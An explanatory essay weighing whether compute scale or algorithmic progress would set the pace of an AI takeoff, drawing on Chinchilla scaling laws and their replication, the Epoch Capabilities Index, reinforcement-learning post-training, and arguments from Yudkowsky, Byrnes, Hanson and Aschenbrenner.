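# Scale or algorithms: which determines how fast AI capabilities rise in a takeoff

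## What takeoff speed is, and what it would mean for scale to be second-order

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from matching human researchers to far surpassing them, and takeoff speed is how quickly they do so. As Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far outdid every human at such work could design an even better machine. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

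Broadly, developers can raise AI capabilities by adding scale, which means bigger models and more computing power, or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same computers. They have done both at once for years, so it is hard to tell from the record which would set the pace in a takeoff. Some forecasters hold that scale would be second-order, meaning that better algorithms would mostly determine how fast capabilities rise and scale would change that speed only modestly. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how they define "second-order".

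### How long a takeoff might last

Estimates of how long a takeoff would last usually range from weeks to many years, though some fall outside that range. In a 2008 debate retold in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the economist Robin Hanson expected an AI revolution to unfold over decades or centuries, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expected it to take between a few hours and a few years. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, restated the gradualist case in terms economists could test, predicting that world output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year.

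Opinion has since moved toward shorter estimates. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation of current trends gives superintelligence within a year. Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), so his 2018 position shouldn't be taken as his current view.

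Estimates of takeoff speed differ partly because people time different things. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), which calls a one-month takeoff fast and a fifty-year takeoff slow, distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in impact. Regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could delay AI's economic effects for decades after the systems had become superhuman. For capabilities, Davidson mostly uses the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead uses milestones, including the full automation of coding and, at the far end, AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A takeoff measured from 20% automation will be longer than one measured from the point when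 AI matches human researchers, even if the two forecasters agree about every event in between.

Speed is also separate from smoothness. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a continuous takeoff as one that follows predictable trends. Such a takeoff could still be over in months if the trends were steep enough.

### Models, data and the uses of compute

Today's leading AI systems are built around large language models. Each is a very long calculation containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size. Before training, the parameters are random and the model produces gibberish. During training, a program has the model guess the next word fragment in a stretch of text, compares the guess with the actual fragment, and shifts the parameters slightly so the guess would have been better. After trillions of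 such corrections, the model writes fluently and can answer questions. Developers then usually train it further on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

Training data is everything the model learns from, including web pages, books, code, expert demonstrations and, increasingly, material that other models generate.

Compute is the field's word for computing work. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. AI companies spend compute on three activities:

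- Training compute goes into producing a model. It rises with the size of the model and with the amount of data.
- Inference compute goes into running the finished model, whether it is answering a customer or working as an automated researcher inside the company.
- Experimental compute goes into research runs that never become a released model. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to try it, usually on smaller models and often many times over.

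Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took the other 10%. Forecasters who write "compute" may mean any of the three uses. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, for instance, models only the inference compute that runs automated researchers, and warns that the results do not cover shortages of compute for training or experiments.

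Memory is a separate limit on the same machines. A chip needs quick access to the numbers it calculates with, so the model's parameters have to be in fast memory close to the processor, along with the model's working record of the text it is processing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs a terabyte for its parameters alone. Memory therefore limits how large a model a given set of chips can run and how many conversations or tasks they can handle at once, even when the chips could do more calculations.

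### Effective compute

Hardware is only part of what determines how capable a trained model is. Researchers also find better architectures (the layout of the calculation), better optimizers (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and better training recipes. These improvements, not counting better data, are called algorithmic progress. Software progress is the wider term for everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability, whether through algorithms, data or training technique.

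Effective compute puts hardware and software on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through software progress:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If better software lets a developer reach a given capability with a third of the compute, software efficiency has tripled, and each FLOP now counts for three of the old ones. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have had to rise to achieve the same improvement, which here is three. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut by a factor of 700 the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. By that measure, a developer who bought no new chips in those seven years would still have 700 times the effective compute.

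The formula assumes that the efficiency factor is the same at every scale, so a method that triples efficiency in a small training run also triples it in a huge one. Some innovations may instead be scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. If such innovations make up much of software progress, effective compute can't be cleanly divided into a hardware part and a software part.

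A variant of the idea applies to running models. Ord models the supply of AI labour as the compute devoted to AI research multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it, and Tadepalli measures effective compute by the number of human researchers it could replace. A tenfold gain in this kind of effective compute provides ten times as many automated researchers of the same ability. Ord points out that a model built on this measure describes an explosion of labour, and that we still lack a model of an intelligence explosion.

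### Three claims about scale

The statement that scale is second-order can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one may be useless for another.

The *past-share* claim is that scale has supplied the smaller part of the growth in capability so far. Testing it requires measuring how fast training compute and software efficiency have each grown.

The *short-run* claim is that scale cannot change much during a brief takeoff, so any change of speed has to come from software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the usual reason. A company can use an improved AI system in its own research almost immediately, while better or more plentiful hardware generally takes years of manufacturing and construction. Tadepalli and Ord both hold compute fixed in their models on similar grounds. The argument depends on the takeoff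 being short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would grow by about 35% over a three-month takeoff but more than 100,000-fold over a ten-year one, which is too much to leave out of a forecast.

The short-run claim concerns only how much the stock of computers grows during the takeoff. Computers still matter, because past scaling has already made the stock at the start enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, at running costs like today's, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

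The *frozen-compute* claim, the most demanding, is that a takeoff would run nearly as fast if compute stopped growing altogether. Forecasters use the term software intelligence explosion for accelerating progress that AI drives by improving its own software while the stock of computers stays fixed. It is a case of self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as people or computers. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that such an explosion could produce dramatically more advanced systems within months. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and a co-author estimate a probability of about 60% that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would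 compress more than ten. A year of progress here means what compute and software together have recently produced in a year, which software would have to achieve alone.

Even that forecast is weaker than the frozen-compute claim as stated. A takeoff could be fast on fixed hardware and much faster on growing hardware, and the forecast includes additional progress from growing compute. A freeze on compute would also slow software progress if researchers need ever larger test runs to find each further improvement. The size of that slowdown would depend on what economists call the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computers, which is how easily more of one can replace the other. If substitution is hard, even a million AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers.

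### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency grows 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 4.5 × 3 = 13.5-fold. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add, so a natural way to divide the credit is by each factor's share of the total logarithm. The natural logarithm of 4.5 is about 1.50 and that of 3 is about 1.10, so training compute accounts for 1.50 of the total 2.60, or 58%.

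Suppose AI researchers triple the pace of software progress while compute grows as before. Software then improves as much in one year as it previously did in three, a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and effective compute grows about 120-fold a year.

| Illustrative arithmetic, per year | Starting pace | Software progress tripled | Tripled, with compute frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | 4.5× | 4.5× | none |
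| Growth in software efficiency | 3× | 27× | 27× |
| Growth in effective compute | 13.5× | about 120× | 27× |
| Compute's share of growth, in logarithms | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Overall pace, in logarithms, against the start | 1 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

Compute grows as fast as before, but its share of growth falls from 58% to 31%. Its share of the acceleration is zero, because all of the acceleration comes from software. So a first-order cause of past growth can be a minor cause of a speed-up. In this example, the past-share claim is false and the short-run claim is true.

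The frozen-compute claim is partly right. Without new computers, progress keeps about 69% of its accelerated pace, which is faster than at the start but not "nearly as fast". The last column also assumes that the freeze doesn't slow software progress. If the freeze halved the pace of software progress by limiting researchers' experiments, effective compute would grow only about 5-fold a year, well below the starting rate of 13.5-fold.

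The starting shares are only as reliable as the inputs used to calculate them. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate of 3.5-fold a year for software progress as a whole and another of 10-fold. At 10-fold, compute's initial share would be 40% instead of 58%, which is enough to reverse the conclusion about the past-share claim.

Something like the middle column may already have happened at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. METR spent 11 weeks examining research there, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarizes the findings. Since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The yardstick was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI combines from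 many benchmarks. METR was confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put the part of the speed-up that AI accounts for at a factor of 1.7. (That these figures lie close to the 1.8 in the table is a coincidence.)

This is evidence for the short-run claim, but it comes from one company and one index. Outsiders cannot fully check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The finding also bears very little on the frozen-compute claim, because ruling out faster growth in training compute does not show that progress would have continued if that growth had stopped. Nor does the quoted finding cover compute for experiments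 or for running AI researchers.

### Four views

On the algorithms-first view, which Yudkowsky has long defended, the decisive advances come from discovering better methods, and these discoveries would drive a takeoff more than scale would. On the compute-first view, growth in computing power determines the rate of progress, and better algorithms follow as researchers get the computing power to find and use them. On the data-first view, most of the gains credited to algorithms actually come from more and better training data. On the inseparable view, many algorithmic improvements show their full value only at large scale, so no one can say how much of the progress is due to algorithms and how much to scale.

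## How parameters, data and training compute become capability

Proponents of all four views accept that training a model with more compute generally improves it. Researchers have measured this improvement and summarised it in scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. A scaling law describes the effect of scale while the software stays the same.

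### The scaling-law formula

Researchers call the model's error its loss. During training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, or word fragment. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%.

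Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from the runs.

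- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because several different words can plausibly come next in most sentences.
- A/N^α, the size term, is the extra loss that comes from having only N parameters, however well the developer trains them.
- B/D^β, the data term, is the extra loss that comes from stopping after D tokens.

Training compute also depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Running a model on one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, or 4N FLOP. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues' more detailed count was within about 10% of this estimate for every model size they checked.

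The constants depend on the architecture, training recipe and training text, so better software changes them. Both exponents were well below one half, the value theory suggests for simpler cases, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged developers to look for training methods that raise them.

### Why size and data grow together

If a developer enlarges the model without adding data, the size term shrinks towards zero but the data term does not change. Likewise, adding data to a model of fixed size shrinks only the data term. Each term also has diminishing returns. With α at about 0.35, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the size term, and the next doubling removes 21% of what is left.

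On a fixed compute budget, 1% more parameters means roughly 1% fewer tokens. The extra parameters lower the size term by about α percent, and the missing tokens raise the data term by about β percent. The best split is the one at which these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND, where C is training compute, shows that the best N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D to C^(α/(α+β)). Because α and β are similar, both exponents are close to one half, so a developer with 100 times the compute should use about 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens.

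Developers had been following different advice. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) had shown that loss falls smoothly as model size, data and compute increase, and that increasing only size or only data brings diminishing returns. But they estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as only C^0.27, so 100 times the compute calls for about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the tokens. GPT-3 and several of its successors accordingly had 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, and their developers trained nearly all of them on about 300 billion tokens.

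Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the error partly to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers lower it gradually over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so their figures for short training came from partway through longer runs, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, many of them below 100 million parameters, and the trend bends as models grow.

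Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new proportions by training Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. This kind of gain counts as algorithmic progress because it needs no additional chips. The comparison is imperfect because it rests on two large runs and Chinchilla also had a better optimizer.

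### What the replication changed

Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods did not quite agree. Two supported about 20 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the constants in the published formula implied about 70. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found out why in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula.

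| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | about 70 | about 20 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because the researchers averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, as they confirmed after the replication appeared. The early stop also explains why they reported such narrow margins of error, which Besiroglu and colleagues calculate would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper added further error by rounding β to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

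The correction removed the contradiction and left the main advice intact. It also lowered the data term for Chinchilla from about 0.14 to about 0.075, which matters for the calculation below. The corrected constants are still uncertain. For example, the estimate for B has a standard error of 1,293.

### A worked example

For Chinchilla, with N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion, the corrected formula gives:

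- size term: 482.01 / (70 billion)^0.3478 ≈ 0.0815
- data term: 2085.43 / (1.4 trillion)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0752
- total loss: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Training compute is 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

If the number of parameters goes to infinity while the data stays at 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term vanishes and the loss falls by 0.081, to about 1.892. That is the lowest loss a model of any size could reach with this much data, and reaching it would take infinite compute.

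Suppose the developer instead has ten times the compute and divides it in the best proportion. The model grows to about 230 billion parameters and the data to about 4.3 trillion tokens. Both terms shrink by about a third, and the loss falls by 0.053. This is less than the infinite model achieves, so a fair comparison has to give both strategies the same compute:

| Training compute, relative to Chinchilla | Fall in loss, all extra compute spent on parameters | Fall in loss, compute split in the best proportion |
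|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.045 | 0.053 |
| 100× | 0.065 | 0.088 |
| 1,000× | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| No limit | 0.081 | 0.157 |

For the first tenfold increase in compute, spending it all on parameters works nearly as well as a balanced split between parameters and data. After that, it falls behind quickly. Even unlimited parameters, trained on the original data, would do no better than about 60 times Chinchilla's compute, properly divided. Adding parameters alone is therefore a weak way to reduce loss. Adding compute works more steadily but also has diminishing returns, since each tenfold increase removes about a third of the loss that remains above E.

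So a forecaster who says that making models bigger will bring little further improvement may be right about parameters but wrong about compute. Parameter counts have also become a poor guide to scale. *Llama 3 8B*, a small model from Meta, had 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or about 1,875 tokens per parameter (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The same survey stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model with more training, because it costs less to run. With the corrected constants, which ignore any improvements in Meta's recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model would have a loss of about 2.02, slightly higher than Chinchilla's, after 22% more training compute, but with about a ninth of the parameters.

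The table also applies the Chinchilla formula far beyond the range of the training runs used to fit it. *Skaling* (2026) compares the formula with a newer one on several sets of training runs. In one test of distant extrapolation, the newer formula had an error of 1.57 and the Chinchilla formula 9.82, but in another their errors were similar, at 2.32 and 2.46. The rows for 1,000 times the compute and for unlimited compute are best read as illustrations of how the formula behaves.

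### From loss to capability

A lower loss is not the same as greater ability in research or programming. The corrected formula gives a loss of about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a small difference, yet their MMLU scores differ by 7.6 percentage points. Forecasts of takeoff need a measure closer to what models can do, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one candidate.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the index as an adaptation of a method from educational testing, which lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets a capability, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope:

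expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the expected score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark results alone, without assuming anything about compute. It then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

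The size of a point is therefore set by convention, and the index has no maximum. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, points are also not linearly related to accuracy. On two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4, an increase in the index from 140 to 150 raises the expected score from 25% to 72% on one and from 39% to 59% on the other.

Cunningham and colleagues used Epoch's data to fit a line relating models' ECI scores to the natural logarithm of their training compute. The slope is about 6.5, which gives:

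gain in ECI ≈ 6.5 × ln(new compute / old compute)

A doubling of training compute (0.69 in natural log units) is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase (2.30 units) with about 15 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by 14 points a year, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to roughly one year of recent progress. Returns diminish here too, because each further 4.5 points requires twice as much compute as the last.

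We can also use this slope to roughly quantify the short-run claim. If training compute grew by 35% during a three-month takeoff, in step with the stock of chips, the formula would give about 2 extra points. The frontier has recently gained about 3.5 points every three months from all sources combined.

However, the slope doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because the models also differ in software. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes capability as a line that rises with compute and shifts left as software improves. Models from different years and companies lie on different lines, and a single line fitted to all the models may not match the slope of any of these lines. Developers have tended to use more compute in later years, when their algorithms and data were also better, so the fit may overstate the effect of compute by including gains from software. Recent small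 models lower the estimate, because they score well with little compute.

The data also has gaps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* acknowledges that training-compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. A cleaner test would train models with the same recipe at several compute budgets and score them all on the same benchmarks. Until someone publishes such a test for frontier models, 6.5 reasonably describes how scores and compute have moved together, but it is weaker evidence of what would happen to scores if only compute changed.

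Cunningham and colleagues also apply the 6.5 to better algorithms, so doubling software efficiency adds the same 4.5 points. This ignores scale-dependent innovations.

### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

The Chinchilla formula covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which they reinforce a model's successful attempts at tasks. The compute required depends on the number of tasks, the number of attempts at each and the length of each attempt. The Chinchilla formula measures data in tokens of text, so there is no obvious way to apply it to reinforcement learning.

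Training after pretraining has produced large gains. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. It attributes all of the improvement in OpenAI's models over 18 months to training after that stage, with rising compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's index is consistent with this: since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. But reasoning models also think for longer when they answer, so the whole difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning compute.

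Much of this growth started from a low base. Kourabi and Patel estimate that in January 2026 the developers of Qwen, a Chinese family of models, were using about 5% as much compute for post-training (everything after pretraining) as for pretraining, and that Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was below 5%. These are a consultancy's estimates, but they show why progress could speed up without much growth in total training compute. If post-training uses 5% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in post-training raises the total from 1.05 units to 1.5, or by 43%. By the ECI slope, that would add only about 2.3 points. If the true gain is larger, the excess will be counted as software progress in a calculation based on total compute, although the developer got it partly by scaling up. The low base is temporary. Once post-training uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold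 increase in post-training multiplies the total by 5.5.

Developers may run short of suitable tasks before they run short of compute. Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build most reinforcement-learning tasks and work out how to grade each one. Kourabi and Patel describe one automated project that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. Copies of websites for models to practise on often cost about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Models also need more attempts at harder tasks, because fewer attempts succeed.

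No well-established public formula yet relates all this to capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning "remain largely unpublished", and Ho finds too little public data on post-training compute to tell even how fast it has grown. AI companies may have such laws for their own models, but outside forecasters mostly have to extend the pretraining results to post-training, which those results didn't cover.

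## The view that algorithms set the speed and scale comes second

People who put algorithms first expect software to change so much during a takeoff that today's scaling laws will be a poor guide to its speed. Yudkowsky made this argument years before the first large language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, have since made different versions of it. Byrnes expects someone to discover a new kind of AI that needs very few chips. Aschenbrenner expects millions of automated researchers to speed up progress on the kind we already have.

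### Reinvestment on fixed hardware

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor. A splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split further atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Likewise, an AI's self-improvement would fizzle out if each improvement led only to a smaller one, which corresponds to k below 1. With k slightly above 1, AI capabilities would grow steadily, as the world economy does. With k far above 1, there would be an intelligence explosion.

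The time each round takes matters as much as k. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, but about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, so its output took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, its output would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, rewriting code is a fast round and building a chip factory is a very slow one. Yudkowsky notes that an investment returning 100-fold in a year is far worse than one returning 1.001-fold in an hour, provided the investor can keep reinvesting. A gain of 0.1% an hour compounds to about 6,300-fold over a year. So he expects an AI to work on its code before it waits for new chips, and to rent existing computers somewhere in between. He grants that the gains from code will eventually reach a ceiling.

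Even critics accept the part about hardware. Jacob Cannell, an engineer, writes in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that new graphics chips take months or years to arrive, not days or weeks. A very short takeoff would therefore have to come from software, but this doesn't show that one is likely. It would be likely only if much better software is possible on existing computers.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that a fast takeoff is possible comes from evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He infers that intelligence did not become drastically harder to improve as it rose, though he calls this version of the argument greatly oversimplified. Selection pressure on the brain was roughly constant, whereas a self-improving AI would get better at improving itself as it became more capable,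 so its intelligence should rise at an accelerating rate. He thinks such an AI would either get stuck early or take off quickly, and that anything in between is unlikely.

Hanson disputed the premise in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). He argued that evolution may have become more efficient over time by building up a library of reusable genetic parts. If so, progress could have been steady even though the problem was getting harder.

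### The brain as proof that better algorithms exist

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, relies on the brain as it is today more than on how it evolved. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden leap in an AI's intelligence.) He thinks large language models will never reach superintelligence, however much developers add to them. His case for an alternative runs roughly as follows:

- People can found companies and invent new sciences, so some algorithm can do these things.
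- The design of the brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, so the algorithm can't be enormously complicated. Byrnes thinks most of its power comes from the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm spread over about 100 million similar units.
- One brain design, without modification, produced farming, computers and rockets. An AI with a comparable algorithm could learn new fields for itself, without developers adapting it to each one.
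- Nobody yet knows how the cortex works, so there is an important learning algorithm still to discover.

The brain also needs little of the kind of data that language models depend on. Byrnes gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which was created by children who grew up without a grammatical language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not develop a grammar by itself.

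Byrnes guesses from this that an AI could learn from scratch to human level on roughly one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics chip), using a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. Compared with Chinchilla, that would be about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Once the new kind of AI was doing anything impressive, he thinks it would need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, and that this would take two years at most. The AI wouldn't have to improve itself for this to happen. He argues that a slow takeoff requires some obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't think of one that would let such an AI become impressive but keep it from going much further.

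Byrnes's argument that a better algorithm exists is much stronger than his numbers. He presents the compute figure as a guess based on his views about what the brain computes, and the figure of 30 person-years is also a judgement. His case does not apply to a takeoff driven by today's kind of AI. He believes language models owe their abilities to huge amounts of compute and research labour, which is close to what people who put scale first say.

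There is also some dispute over how much it takes to train a brain. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that a person takes 20 years of food to train, and that evolution had to produce the person first. The food is a small amount of energy. At 2,000 kilocalories a day, 20 years of it contains about 17,000 kilowatt-hours, which a 20-megawatt data centre uses in under an hour. Evolution is the stronger objection. The small genome limits how much knowledge evolution can have built into the brain, but it doesn't limit how much trial and error went into finding the design. So the brain is good evidence that an efficient algorithm exists, but poor evidence that researchers can find one without a lot of trial and error.

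### What larger brains bought

Both camps also cite the history of brain size as evidence. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees. According to a summary by Kaj Sotala in Hanson and Yudkowsky, the human brain is three times as large as that of a standard primate of our body size, and the prefrontal cortex is six times as large.

People who put scale first think the enlargement of the human brain explains much of human intelligence by itself. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. In its cell counts, at least, it is a scaled-up primate brain. If more of the same tissue produced human intelligence, making models bigger may also greatly increase their capabilities.

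Yudkowsky draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if making an *Australopithecus* brain four times larger had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. Most of the difference must therefore come from better algorithms. Neuron counts don't refute this, because two brains with the same number of cells can be wired differently.

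Yudkowsky's closer analysis, though, makes the effects of brain size and algorithms hard to separate. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking on 19%. If more thinking brought little extra advantage, selection would shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere, for instance on the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead, so he infers that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light. A larger brain also makes better algorithms more valuable. A hominid with a spider-sized brain would have gained so little from each algorithmic improvement that many of these improvements would never have spread.

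Yudkowsky concludes that large gains in intelligence don't require exponentially more hardware, since our ancestors did not need brains a hundred times larger. That seems right, and it counts against any model in which every gain in ability requires a huge increase in compute. But he admits that we can learn very little from the evolutionary record about how much a larger brain would achieve with the same algorithms, and we would need to know that to rank the two causes. His account of evolution fits the view that scale and algorithms are inseparable at least as well as it fits his own.

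Differences among living people don't supply the number either. Brain size correlates with measured IQ at about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or disease could explain part of that. Hanson attributes the gap between humans and chimpanzees to people's ability to save and pass on knowledge that used to die with its owner. If he is right, part of the gap comes from neither larger brains nor better individual thinking.

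As a rough comparison with current AI, four times the training compute is associated with a gain of about 9 points by the ECI slope in the previous section, or about eight months of recent progress. If the difference between a chimpanzee and a human is much larger than that, then either brains benefit more from size than language models do, or size explains only part of the difference.

### Unused hardware capacity

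If better software makes hardware more valuable, a discovery could suddenly make existing chips far more useful. Forecasters call this unused potential a hardware overhang. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky contrasted the hominid brain, which grew about fivefold in five million years, with an AI that expands onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. He also saw an overhang in speed, since neurons fire perhaps 100 times per second, while an ordinary processor of the time took two billion steps per second. He suspected that a properly programmed midsize computer cluster could think much faster than a person, even with less total computing power.

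He also thought AI would need very little hardware. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes his rough estimate that a mind of roughly human intelligence could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996.

Cannell rejects the argument from speed. A modern chip has almost 100 billion transistors, and a program that performs one step at a time leaves nearly all of them idle. The practical way to use such a chip is to do a great many calculations at once, as the brain does. This criticism holds up well, because today's AI runs on highly parallel graphics chips, and the fast serial processor that impressed Yudkowsky has turned out to matter less.

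An overhang is still possible in a broader sense, because companies now own large numbers of chips that could run more efficient AI as soon as someone invents it. But the size of the jump depends on past scaling, which determines how many chips are available. Some people conclude that developers should race ahead now, before a larger overhang builds up. The website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls this practically a non sequitur, because building AIs sooner doesn't teach anyone how to make them care about the right things (*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*).

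### Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decade in a year

In *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024), a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner asks whether automated researchers could make ten years of algorithmic progress in one. He puts the recent pace at half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold. Ten years at that pace would multiply efficiency 100,000-fold. His argument does not rely on a new kind of AI or a desktop computer.

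He estimates that the chips available for running AI in 2027 could support about 100 million human-equivalent researchers, compared with a few hundred people at a leading laboratory. The estimate assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, 100 million AI researchers would produce about 14 trillion tokens a day, close to the 15 trillion Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. The AI researchers might soon run at ten or more times human speed.

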